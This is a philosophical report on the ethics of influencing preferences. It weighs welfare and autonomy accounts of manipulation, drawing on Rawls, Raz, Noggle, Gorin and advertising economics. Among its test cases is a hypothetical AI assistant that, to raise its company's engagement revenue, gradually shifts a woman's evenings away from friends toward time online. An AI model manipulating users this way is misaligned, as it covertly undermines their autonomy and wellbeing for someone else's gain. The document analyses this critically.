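# The ethics of influencing people's preferences, and the Rawlsian arguments against manipulating them

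## What it is to influence a preference, and the ideas from Rawls needed to judge it

A preference is a ranking of options by what a person wants or values. Parents, schools, advertisers, governments and, increasingly, AI systems change people's preferences, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a side effect. Almost everyone thinks some of this influence is acceptable and some is wrong. The ethics of influencing preferences is the study, within moral and political philosophy, of what separates the two. Several of its main arguments draw on the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), although he wrote mostly about the justice of institutions and little about persuasion.

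In this report, *preference shaping* means any influence that changes what a person prefers, whether or not it is objectionable. *Preference manipulation* means preference shaping that is objectionable, or that the writer under discussion considers objectionable. Writers disagree about what makes shaping manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that an influence is manipulative when it fails to engage the person's capacity for reflective choice.

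### Four cases

A nine-year-old girl has shown no interest in music. Her music teacher plays her recordings, takes her to concerts and lends her a cello. Two years later she loves music and would rather practise than do almost anything else.

An advertiser is selling a soft drink that tastes much like its rivals. The campaign shows only rich and admired people holding it, and buyers come to want it for the status it seems to give.

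A hypothetical pill makes whoever takes it love a different life. Before taking it, a carpenter is devoted to his wife, his friends and his craft. Afterwards he cares for none of them and wants only to live alone and solve chess problems, which satisfies him more than his old life did. He might swallow the pill knowingly, or someone might slip it into his coffee.

An AI assistant helps a woman plan her evenings, and the company that runs it earns more the longer she stays online. Over a year, the assistant's suggestions drift from hikes and dinners with friends toward games, short videos and chats with the assistant. No single suggestion is false or pushy, but by the end she prefers to spend her evenings online.

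The pill is science fiction, but the assistant goes only a little beyond what already exists. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender system that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows people more and more short, fast, high-stimulation content. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems which learn an individual's tastes might gradually shift them in commercially valuable directions. The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects on moral values, which are deeper than tastes.

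### Beliefs, options, choices and preferences

Someone who wants a shopper to buy a soft drink can influence her in several ways. He can tell her that it contains less sugar than she thought, which changes a belief. He can buy up the shelf space so that the shop stocks nothing else, which changes her options. He can put the bottle at eye level beside the till, which prompts a choice. Or he can change her preference, which none of the other methods does, by getting her to rank the drink higher than before while the facts, the prices and the shelves stay the same.

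The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes preferences, which are states of mind, from choices, which are actions. Choices don't always reflect preferences, since people choose out of habit or commitment as well as from concern for their own welfare. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as whether they win a lottery. So a new choice is only weak evidence of a new preference. A better test is whether the person chooses differently when the information, the options and their presentation stay the same. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a similar test for AI systems when nobody can observe the preferences directly, which is to compare what the person would do in a fixed decision context under two ways of running the system. This is hard to carry out because nobody can observe what the woman would have chosen if she had never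 used the assistant.

The lines between the four also blur, as changes in belief show. Many wants depend on other wants plus a belief about the facts, and they disappear when the belief does. A shopper who wants the drink only because she thinks it healthy will stop wanting it when she learns otherwise, though her underlying preferences have not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such changes from changes in what a person values, but it also discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt that shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. A rich man has an aversion to luxury goods that he acquired during a poor childhood. If he avoids them because he still fears running out of money, checking his bank balance should cure him. But if the aversion has become a trait that no longer depends on his beliefs about money, he can know exactly how rich he is and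 still dislike luxury.

The advertised drink is harder to classify. One could say that the buyers wanted status all along and have merely learned of a way to get it, so that only a belief changed. One could also say that the option changed, because the drink really does impress people once everybody has seen the campaign, which makes it a different product from the one on sale last year. Or one could say that the buyers now like the drink itself and will go on liking it after the fashion has passed. The economist Gary Becker once held that all human behaviour can be seen as the pursuit of a stable set of preferences, which would favour the first two descriptions in every such case. Kniess (2021) points out in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* that Becker later revised this position. There are good reasons to doubt the original version, since imitation, parental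 influence and habit explain changes in people's behaviour well, and behaviour also varies with age, hormones and blood sugar. In any case, the stable-preference description looks forced for the pill, because it implies that the carpenter wanted satisfaction all along and that his wife was one means of getting it.

Repeatedly prompting a choice can change a preference. The standard example is a cafeteria, which Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler used to defend *nudges*, arrangements that steer people without forbidding them anything. If customers pass the salad bar on the way to the burgers, more of them buy salad. Kniess agrees that one such lunch won't stop anyone loving burgers. But if the law made the layout permanent, and some people never ate in any other sort of cafeteria, their tastes would probably adapt to it over the years. Kniess describes several ways this can happen.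 People read a default as advice or as a sign of what is popular, they try the thing and find they like it, and repeated exposure to almost anything tends to produce some liking for it (psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect). In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that preferences and behaviour cause each other. A recommender system designed only to get the next click can therefore start a loop that changes what its users want, even if nobody intended it.

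Options act on wants as well. People who cannot get something often stop wanting it, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference.

It therefore seems best to treat belief, option, choice and preference as four things that an influence may alter, often several at once, rather than as four separate kinds of act. The music teacher also works through exposure. If exposure is acceptable when the teacher uses it but suspect when the assistant does, something other than the mechanism must explain why.

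### Why influence cannot simply be banned

A general rule against changing other people's preferences would condemn most of what people do to one another. People's wants have causes they did not choose, including their parents, language, neighbours and the economy they grew up in (Rawls thought the economy's influence perfectly obvious). Even parents who resolved to leave their daughter's tastes alone would shape them, because a hands-off upbringing tends to produce tastes of its own.

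Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one: Values are malleable*, gives a more general reason. People have limited minds and keep meeting things they have never considered. Nobody is born with an attitude to all of them, so a person who meets something really new has to form one, and on Ammann's account this changes that person's values. Ammann gives the example of a child who hates violence. The child could become a pacifist, or come to think that only a strong state keeps the peace, and the early leaning does not settle which. Ammann uses this example to answer the objection that the later value was latent all along.

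Ammann also distinguishes between *developing* a value (adding one without giving up another), *refining* one and *replacing* one. The pupil's love of music is mostly a development, while the carpenter's pill replaces nearly everything he cared about, which may be part of why the pill disturbs people more. But replacing a value is not always a loss. In one of Ammann's examples, Anna gives up meat after changing her mind about the moral standing of animals.

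Sometimes people want their preferences changed. The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose work Ammann discusses, calls this aspiration, in which a person pursues something whose value she only partly grasps so far. Suppose the pupil, now fifteen, suspects there is something in Beethoven's late quartets that she cannot yet hear, and asks her teacher for help. A ban on preference shaping would forbid the teacher from helping her.

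Still, as Kniess formulates it, the argument that some influence is inevitable shows only that exerting influence is not impermissible where it is unavoidable. It doesn't settle which way to steer people, and many influences are avoidable. A cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, but nobody has to put the pill in the coffee, and the company could have given its assistant a target other than time online. We still need to ask which influences are objectionable and why.

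### The ideas from Rawls

Rawls's theory of *justice as fairness*, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), concerns the terms on which free and equal people with very different aims can live together. It applies to the *basic structure*, which is a society's main political, legal and economic institutions considered as one system. This includes the constitution, the rules of property and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the norms that regulate the family. An advertiser or a software company operates inside the basic structure, so using Rawls's ideas to judge what it does to one customer means extending them. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) cautioned that his conception of the person describes citizens in their political and social relations, and that he did not offer it as an ideal for friendship or personal life.

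A person's *conception of the good* is her view of what makes a human life worthwhile for her. It normally contains her final ends, which she pursues for their own sake, and her attachments and loyalties to particular people and groups. It also includes some religious, philosophical or moral outlook through which she makes sense of these. The carpenter's marriage, friendships and craft are part of his conception of the good. Kniess, in *Shaping People's Preferences*, treats preferences in general as components of a person's conception of the good. But a liking for one soft drink over another is at most a very small part of it, and an argument for protecting people's deepest aims may give little reason to protect their taste in drinks. Rawls allows that someone may affirm the tradition in which her parents raised her, or take her ends on faith without examining them, and he thinks it is not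 political philosophy's role to criticise her for it.

Rawls ascribes *two moral powers* to every citizen. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to be moved to act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. This capacity is distinct from the conception a person holds at any given time. The chess pill replaces the carpenter's conception of the good but may not impair his ability to revise it. A different pill might leave all his aims unchanged while making him unable ever to reconsider them.

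In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls turns this distinction into a ranking of interests. He gives each person two *highest-order interests*, one in developing and exercising each of the two moral powers. The person's interest in advancing whatever conception of the good they have at the time is only "higher-order", and ranks below these. So the interest in being able to form and revise one's aims ranks above the interest in achieving any one of them.

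*Primary goods* are the things people need whatever their conception of the good happens to be. Rawls lists five kinds:

- the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience;
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities;
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning those features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth.

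Rawls drew up his list of primary goods by asking what citizens with the two moral powers would need in order to exercise those powers and pursue a wide range of ends, not by surveying what people want. One attraction of primary goods is that we can compare people's shares of them without inspecting anyone's psychology. For example, we can check the public record to see whether the law protects liberty of conscience, but we can't measure a citizen's satisfaction that way.

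The *original position* is the thought experiment Rawls uses to select principles of justice. In it, parties who each represent a citizen must agree on principles for the basic structure, choosing from a short list drawn from the history of political philosophy. A *veil of ignorance* keeps them from knowing the social position, abilities, psychological leanings and conception of the good of the people they represent, though they know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work. Because they do not know these citizens' aims, they try to secure primary goods for them. In Rawls's later work, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, the parties want these goods because of the highest-order interests. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody ever made cannot bind anybody. Rawls replied that the original position helps people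 work out what follows from convictions about fairness they already hold, and creates no new obligations.

### Where an influence might go wrong

Any influence on a person's preferences involves a result, a process and two parties, and a critic may object to any of these.

Critics can judge an influence by how the person's life goes afterwards. On that basis, they can easily object to the assistant if the woman ends the year lonelier than she began it. The objection to the pill is much less obvious, because the carpenter is by stipulation more satisfied than before. Anyone who still thinks he has lost something must say what, and Rawls's account of final ends and attachments offers one way to do that.

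Whether the carpenter takes the pill knowingly or drinks it unknowingly in coffee, the result is the same interest in solving chess problems, but the process differs. To judge the process, we ask whether the person could notice, understand and resist the influence, and whether it left her able to reconsider.

The relation between the parties also matters. The company knows much more about the woman than she knows about it, and it profits from the change in her. But the complaint cannot be only that they are unequal, because the teacher also has power over the pupil, who at nine could hardly have refused the lessons. Rawls's views about fair shares also bear on who should bear the burden when one party creates a taste and the other has to live with it.

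Most disagreement in the field is about how much weight each of these deserves. The simplest position gives all the weight to the result.

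## The view that only the effect on people's lives matters

On the welfare view, shaping people's preferences is never wrong in itself. It is objectionable only when it makes life go worse for the person influenced or for someone else.

### The case for judging by results

This view fits many ordinary judgements. The music teacher used repeated exposure to influence a child who had not asked for it, and hardly anyone minds, because the girl's life is richer. The AI assistant used the same method, and people mind because the woman sees less of her friends. Far fewer people would object if she had moved from solitary games toward dinners with friends. The view also explains why manipulators have a bad reputation, since people who secretly change what others want usually do it for their own benefit and usually leave the others worse off.

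Someone who objects to influencing people's preferences even when everyone gains must explain what is wrong with it. They might say that the person lost something valuable, but the welfare view can count that loss, so the original estimate of the gain was wrong. Otherwise, they must say that the influence is wrong even though it makes nobody's life worse, and so forbid something that is better for the person they want to protect.

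A defender of this view can even count people's dislike of the influence itself. Economists usually write a person's utility as U(C(P)), where P is a policy and C(P) is the bundle of goods the person gets under it, so the policy matters only through the goods. In *On some difficulties*, the economist Frank Hahn (1982) proposed U(P, C(P)) instead, because people also care how they come by what they have. Hahn imagines someone who freely works a five-day week and wakes up to find that a new law orders him to do so at the same wage. His hours and income are unchanged, yet he may reasonably feel a great deal worse off. This is still the welfare view, since the order matters only through its effect on utility. Similarly, if a carpenter would hate to have his coffee drugged, drugging it frustrates his preference, and a defender can count that against the drugging.

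If the pill also removes the carpenter's dislike of being drugged, the welfare theorist must decide whether a preference that no longer exists still counts.

### Which preferences measure the gain?

If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, gains are easy enough to measure while preferences stay the same, but harder to measure when they change. Heathwood, a philosopher who defends this kind of theory, describes a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but whose taste changes a week before the party. Should the band play what he wanted for decades or what he has wanted for a week? Richard Brandt, who had once defended the theory, concluded that no version of it could work because desires are unstable. Deliberately shaping preferences makes the problem worse, because whoever changes a person's preferences also changes the standard for judging whether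 that person is better off.

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) found a class of cases in which a policy's effect on welfare has the same sign whether we judge it by people's old preferences or their new ones. In the simplest version, a monopolist's advertising makes consumers willing to pay more for its product, and the firm chooses the price and amount of advertising that maximize its profit. Dixit and Norman showed that if the government orders a small cut in advertising, welfare rises whether we use the preferences people had under the heavier advertising or those they have under the lighter advertising. This is true even when the monopolist's profits count as part of welfare.

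Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a soft drink costs $1 a bottle to make, demand curves are straight lines, and the firm sells 1,000 bottles a day at $2. After the cut in advertising, its most profitable price is $1.98 and it sells 980. Consumers save two cents on each of those 980 bottles, or $19.60 in all. The two yardsticks give different results only for the 20 bottles that people no longer buy. By the old preferences, these were worth slightly more than $2 each, so consumers lose about 20 cents in all by going without them. By the new preferences, they were worth slightly less than $1.98 each, so consumers had been overpaying for them by about 60 cents in all. The consumers' gain is therefore $19.40 by the old preferences and $20.20 by the new ones. The firm loses about $40 a day on sales but saves about the same on advertising, because a small change from the most profitable level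 of advertising barely affects profit.

The table shows the same pattern in general form, using invented points. Each row shows how well each of the two situations satisfies one set of preferences.

| | Situation before the change | Situation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences held before | 10 | 12 |
| By the preferences held after | 14 | 17 |

The numbers in both rows rise, so the change is an improvement by either set of tastes. This conclusion doesn't require comparing a number in one row with a number in the other, and Hahn points out that Dixit and Norman carefully avoid doing so. They never ask whether people are better off having the tastes that heavy advertising gives them.

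With the AI assistant, the rows could easily conflict:

| | Evenings with friends | Evenings online |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences held before | 10 | 4 |
| By the preferences held after | 3 | 12 |

The woman has lost six points by her old preferences and gained nine by her new ones. The company might reply that she used to get 10 from her evenings and now gets 12. But this compares numbers from different rows, which is meaningful only if the two sets of preferences share a common scale. Adding the loss of six to the gain of nine also requires a common scale.

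Hahn thinks that, for a very wide class of policies, judging a policy by people's preferences before it will lead to a different conclusion than judging it by their preferences afterward. For example, if greater income equality led people to care less about commodities and more about the quality of their work, they might judge the new distribution of income quite differently than they would have beforehand.

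Other economists also disputed the advertising result in two comments, both titled *Advertising and Welfare* like the original paper. Fisher and McGowan (1979) argued that the calculation should include what consumers gain directly from the advertising, such as any prestige it lends the drink. In effect, they wanted the comparison between rows that Dixit and Norman had avoided. Shapiro (1980) showed that the result can fail when there is more than one consumer. Advertising may make some people want the drink much more and others hardly at all, and the bottles then go to the people who now value them most. Dixit and Norman missed this gain because they assumed that the earlier distribution was already efficient by the later tastes.

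The argument also depends on advertising raising the price, which it often doesn't do. In the 1960s, eyeglasses cost substantially more in American states that banned eyeglass advertising than in states that allowed it. But this evidence is mostly about advertising of shops and prices, so we can infer little from it about campaigns meant to change people's tastes.

I think the result is still a useful but narrow test. When a change is good or bad by both sets of preferences, the welfare theorist can judge it without knowing which set matters more. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* gives an even clearer case. Sellers spend part of their stock on promotion, the price moves in their favour, and they end up consuming more of both goods in the economy. The buyers must then have less of both, so they are worse off by any ordinary preferences. But Steedman adds that even when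 both sets of preferences agree, economists should ask how people came by them.

### Holding the preferences fixed

One response is to deny that the preferences changed. In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) treat an advertisement as something people consume alongside the product. Consumers have fixed preferences over products and advertisements together, and seeing an advertisement makes them want more of the product, much as going to the cinema makes people want popcorn. Because these preferences stay fixed, they provide a single standard for judging the advertisement. It is a good if people would pay to have it, and a bad if someone would have to pay them to accept it.

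This theory supports advertisers less than it seems to. According to *Accounting for Tastes*, an account of Becker and Murphy's work from Chicago Booth, the business school where both taught, the two believe that many television advertisements make viewers anxious, envious or guilty and still sell the product, much as divorce or unemployment leads people to drink more. They prefer to interpret the programmes as compensation to viewers for the advertisements. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, argues that the model mostly supports John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who had accused advertisers of manufacturing wants. In the model, an advertisement that makes people discontented with what they own can work just as well as one that adds glamour to the product. Billboards are the worst case, because passers-by get no programme in return for looking at them.

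So a critic of the soft-drink campaign could accept the whole theory and still say that the campaign made people's lives worse. But the theory does not determine which fixed preferences to ascribe to people. Hahn illustrates this problem with education and books. Suppose education makes people care more for reading. We could say that everyone has the same preferences over "effective books" and that education makes each book more effective, so that an educated person with one book is as well off as an uneducated person with ten. In symbols, utility is V(eb, c), where e is education, b is books and c is everything else. But one could also argue for V(b/e, c), under which educated people need more books to be as satisfied as before. An educated person who buys more books may fit either formula, although education benefits her as a reader under the first and burdens her under the second.

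The pill is a clearer example of the same point. Even if the carpenter wanted satisfaction all along, the pill may have made chess a more efficient source of it, or it may have destroyed his ability to get any from his marriage. The verdict depends on which description is right, and calling his preferences fixed doesn't settle that.

### Ranking one's possible selves

Hahn also considers the common approach of asking people which preferences they would rather have. Someone may pay a hypnotist to rid him of his taste for cigarettes, or vote socialist because he believes he would be less greedy under socialism. So besides his ordinary preferences, he has a ranking of the different people he could be, which Hahn calls a *super-utility* function. A government deciding how much to spend on education could use this ranking to weigh what people lose by consuming less against what they gain by becoming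 people they would rather be.

Hahn's first doubt is that people may rank these selves badly. Someone who has always been aggressive may not know what it is like to be meek. A welfare theorist could perhaps accept such mistakes, since people misjudge ordinary purchases too. The second, more serious doubt is that the method is meant to replace a changing preference with an unchanging one, but the ranking of selves may change too. In one society people might rather have a soldier's preferences than a scholar's, and in another the reverse. If schooling makes people glad to have educated tastes, then educated and uneducated people will disagree about what those tastes are worth, and the conflict between the rows will recur in their rankings of selves. Hahn claims only that policy has some effect on these rankings, but that is enough to keep the method from being a general solution.

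Some theorists imagine people choosing among all the preferences they might have, before any society has shaped them. Hahn sees some value in this as a thought experiment but says an economist has no chance of discovering those pre-social preferences. In Hahn's view, an economist asked how much to spend on cultivating educated tastes will have to consult his own preferences. This seems right to me as a point about measurement, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about which self would be better off. Theories of welfare try to say what that fact would be.

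### The pill and the replaceability of attachments

The carpenter's pill is a variant of one that the philosopher Richard Arneson described in 2006. Arneson imagines being married to Sam, committed to particular relatives and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would immediately, and without expense or hardship, replace these desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It would also raise the total satisfaction of his desires over his lifetime. Assuming that Sam and the others would be fine, the question is whether the pill would be good for Arneson.

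A hedonist holds that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life go well. If the pill brings more pleasure over Arneson's whole life, after subtracting any distress beforehand, it is better for Arneson. The hedonist can apply the same standard before and after the pill, because pleasure counts the same at both times. A drawback is that Sam matters to Arneson's welfare only as a source of pleasure, so an equally good source could replace Sam without making Arneson worse off.

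Whether the pill is good for Arneson depends on the version of the preference-satisfaction theory. On one version, a person's good consists in getting what they want while they still want it. This version handles the birthday party well, since it implies that the guest of honour should hear whatever he wants to hear on the night. It also favours the pill, because Arneson will have his new desires when he gets the sermons and the television. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described another version, in which a man's future good is what he would now desire if he foresaw and vividly imagined everything that would follow from each course open to him. On this version, the pill is worse for Arneson if, knowing all this, he still wants his life with Sam.

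An objective-list theorist thinks that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Swapping a marriage and a career in philosophy for television is then a clear loss, however much Arneson would enjoy it. But this objection depends on what replaces the marriage and the career. Suppose the pill instead made him leave Sam for an equally loving marriage to someone else, and philosophy for equally good work in physics. On this theory he would be no worse off, and a little extra pleasure would make him better off, because the theory gives weight to love and achievement in general and not to his particular marriage or work.

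So all of these theories except Sidgwick's version, which judges by what the person wants now, can treat a person's attachments as replaceable. Rawls thought this reason enough to reject welfare as a public measure of people's good. Some philosophers accept this implication. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, argues that, as far as self-interest goes, people do equally well by adjusting their wants to their circumstances or their circumstances to their wants. The philosopher Dale Dorsey disagrees. He describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She could take the last tests, or she could take a pill that would make her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way but still thinks the pill imprudent, because a preference she will have only if she takes the pill cannot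 be a reason for taking it.

Heathwood suspects that people agree with Dorsey because they dislike mind-altering pills, because Faith's wish is an old one, and because being an astronaut looks like the greater achievement. Heathwood therefore gives an example without these features, in which Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He slightly prefers white, but if he thought about it a little longer he would come to prefer grey, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. Dorsey's principle implies that Riesen should choose white now, since the preference for grey will exist only if he goes on thinking. That is hard to believe, because it doesn't seem to matter what he does.

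The example shows that a new preference can sometimes be worth as much as an old one, but I doubt it shows much about Arneson's marriage, because Riesen has no attachment to white. Heathwood treats how long someone has wanted something as a distortion to be removed, but with a spouse or a life's work, the shared history is a large part of what the person stands to lose. Heathwood's argument is also about what is prudent for the person choosing. Even if Faith has as much reason to take the pill as to refuse it, it doesn't follow that someone else may put it in her coffee.

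### Giving no credit for created preferences

Preference-affecting views are meant to keep the focus on welfare without making attachments replaceable. They favour satisfying the preferences people have, and are neutral about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. They are modelled on the view in population ethics that it is good to make people happy but not, in itself, good to create more happy people. One version counts only the preferences that exist now, and another counts only those that will exist whatever we choose. Both exclude the second row of the assistant table, where the change scores 12 against 3, because the assistant created those preferences. That leaves the first row, where the woman has lost six points. Likewise, no amount of satisfied television-watching can make up for the loss of Sam.

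One of Heathwood's examples is a problem for a view that ignores every preference that depends on the choice. Steven has severe depression and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold, for the rest of his life. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. At the moment he doesn't care about the weather, or even about whether he will later like the climate he lives in. Clearly he should take Drug C. But he will like the cold only if he takes it, so the view cannot explain why he should.

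A defender could answer that created preferences count against a choice when they go unsatisfied but never count in its favour. Drug W would make Steven long for warmth while he is in Fargo, so Drug C is better. This answer handles Steven's case but gives an odd result for the music teacher. The pupil's love of music never counts in favour of the lessons, however much joy it brings, while every evening when she longs to play and cannot counts against them. The answer therefore implies that the teacher has done her a slight disservice, unless music serves something she already wanted.

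A view that protects only present preferences also has a problem with timing. Once the carpenter has drunk the coffee, he loves chess and no longer loves his wife. On this view, the same objection that applied to giving him the pill an hour earlier now applies to giving him an antidote against his will.

On a mixed view, satisfying created preferences counts for something, but less than satisfying the preferences a person already has. Someone who holds this view could approve of the music lessons and still reject the pill when the gain is small. But unless the view also caps the total weight of satisfying created preferences, a pill that creates and satisfies enough of them will outweigh the marriage, and the attachment will still be replaceable.

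## The view that the process matters: autonomy and manipulation

Many philosophers hold that an influence on someone's preferences can be wrong because of how it works, even if the person ends up better off. On the welfare view, a man who finds that someone has drugged his coffee can complain only that he dislikes being drugged or that his life will go worse. These philosophers think he has a more direct complaint about how he was influenced.

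### Raz's claim

The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz put this view briefly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he compares manipulation with coercion. A robber who demands money at gunpoint takes away his victim's option of keeping both her money and her life. Manipulation leaves a person's options intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Raz thought of an autonomous person as the author of her own life. If someone else manipulates how she forms her aims, she is no longer the author, even though she still has the same options.

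This describes the woman with the AI assistant quite well. She could have phoned a friend on any evening of the year, but she came to rank the ways of spending an evening differently.

It is hard to say what "perverts" means. It helps to separate this question from whether manipulation is always wrong. Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), argues that we can define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, since manipulating a spouse to reduce a serious risk to the spouse's health might be a good thing to do. Most philosophers likewise think that manipulation is at most presumptively wrong. For example, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has a good enough excuse.

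### Four accounts of what goes wrong

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. Sunstein's idea that manipulation fails to engage reflective choice is similar. The pill in the coffee clearly fits the dominant view, because it makes the carpenter love chess without any thinking on the carpenter's part. *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives another example, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

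Few everyday influences bypass thought that completely. But if any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, which is one way to read Raz, the account covers far too much. It includes frightening pictures on cigarette packets, appeals to imagine how another person feels, and dressing up for an interview. It also includes the music teacher, since hearing a cello repeatedly is not an argument for loving it. A defender could reply that being moved by music is a way of finding out that it is worth hearing, so feelings can respond to reasons too. That is plausible, but it leaves open which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which the account was supposed to explain.

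Other writers think the problem is that the influence is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition separates the teacher, who has nothing to hide, from whoever drugged the coffee. It probably also covers the assistant, because although the woman sees every suggestion, she doesn't know that the company earns more the longer she stays online, or that the way she spends her evenings is gradually changing. The soft-drink campaign is less clear. Viewers know that the company wants their money, and they can see the glamour, but they may not notice how it affects them.

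The political philosopher Ben Colburn sets a stricter standard. He objects to influences that work only if the person does not know about them, because she has not decided for herself on a preference caused in this way. This suggests testing an influence by telling people exactly how it works and seeing whether it still does. The pupil would still love music. Nobody knows whether the woman's evenings would have changed in the same way had she known how the influence worked, but the company could find out by showing half its users a monthly chart of how their evenings had changed and what the company earned from it.

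Manipulation need not be hidden, however. Nagging and guilt trips usually work in the open. *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft by Gorin, describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of them a recovering alcoholic. Her rival keeps drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness, and is open about why. She relapses and loses the promotion. Colburn can accept this case, since covert influence need not be the only threat to autonomy. A harder case for him is a father whose teenage son rejects every book he recommends, and who therefore leaves a good novel on the kitchen table as if he had forgotten it. This works only if the boy doesn't notice, but it is hard to believe that it does much damage to his autonomy.

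The alcoholic's case suggests that manipulators exploit weaknesses. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that they work either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In one of Sunstein's test cases, which closely resembles the assistant, a social media platform uses AI to learn which videos each user is most likely to click on, and some users, many of them teenagers, seem to become addicted. This case fits Rudinow's account, and so does the soft-drink campaign if the wish for status is a weakness. But a nine-year-old's readiness to love what an admired adult loves is just as easy to play on. If we call the child's readiness openness and the wish for status a weakness, we are already assuming that music is a better thing to want than status. And the pill exploits no weakness, since it would work on anyone.

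The last of the four accounts, which the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, defines manipulation by the influencer's own standards. On this account, manipulators try to give other people beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulators' own ideals, such as a belief they think is false or an emotion they think doesn't suit the situation. So a teacher who sincerely thinks music is worth loving does not manipulate the pupil, while an advertiser who knows that the drink makes nobody admirable does manipulate the buyers. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account of manipulation but argues that it fails.

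Suppose the person who drugs the coffee sincerely believes that a solitary life of chess is the best life. By his own standards he is improving the carpenter, so this account has the problem that his act doesn't count as manipulation. Some philosophers therefore replace the influencer's standards with objective ones. But then we must know which desires are actually faulty, which means judging the preference as well as how it came about.

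The assistant raises a different problem, because software may have no standards of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. Such an algorithm could easily end up influencing people in ways we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk suggests that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people any reasons for what they come to do or want. This seems right about the company in the example. It may not have wanted to separate the woman from her friends, but it set a target and never checked how the system was reaching it.

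In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle widens his earlier account, defining manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Acting against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake, so the definition covers the alcoholic as well as the victim of a trick. The definition is easier to apply to beliefs than to preferences, because a love of chess is not false. The most promising reply is that the mistake lies in the process, since the carpenter comes to love chess because of a chemical rather than anything he has found in the game. Even so, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in the way that manipulation is. People make mistakes all the time without being wronged, whereas people who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel violated.

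### Good reasons, good results and a fair complaint

Manipulation does not always damage people's reasoning, because someone can manipulate by giving good reasons. Gorin describes two such cases. In one, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure that she will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Everything she comes to believe in that time is what a well-informed and rational person would believe. If she later reads about the plan in his diary, she can fairly say that he was manipulating her all along.

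In the other case, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living, so James gives him the best arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin concludes that manipulation need not bypass or subvert reason, and suggests that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. James chose his arguments because they would work, and would have used bad ones if those had worked better. The case would be similar if an assistant recommended wonderful hikes for a year only because the company wanted users to trust it when it began selling games.

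These examples challenge Raz's idea. If they succeed, the fault can lie in the manipulator's attitude even when nothing is wrong with how the other person forms preferences. The philosopher Massimo Renzo tries to connect the manipulator's fault with the way the other person forms preferences. On Renzo's view, the manipulator uses the other person's ability to respond to reasons as a tool. This includes someone who manipulates a friend for the friend's good, because the manipulator still imposes an end on the friend.

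*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses a kindly manipulator, the heroine of the French film *Amélie*, who secretly sets out to make people happy. She engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Her intentions and most of the results are good, but the people she manipulates could fairly complain if they found out.

The essay explains this with what it calls the *veto power view*, rather than by saying, as one might expect, that Amélie violates their autonomy. On this view, love, knowledge and pleasure benefit a person only if she is willing to have them, and to have them in the way she does. Someone still getting over a former partner may not be open to a love affair, however blissful. If a friend secretly arranges one, the friend gives her nothing that is good for her as things stand. If she does fall in love,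 the friend has changed what is in her interests without serving the interests she had. The essay allows for exceptions, such as someone whose interests have shrunk during a depression.

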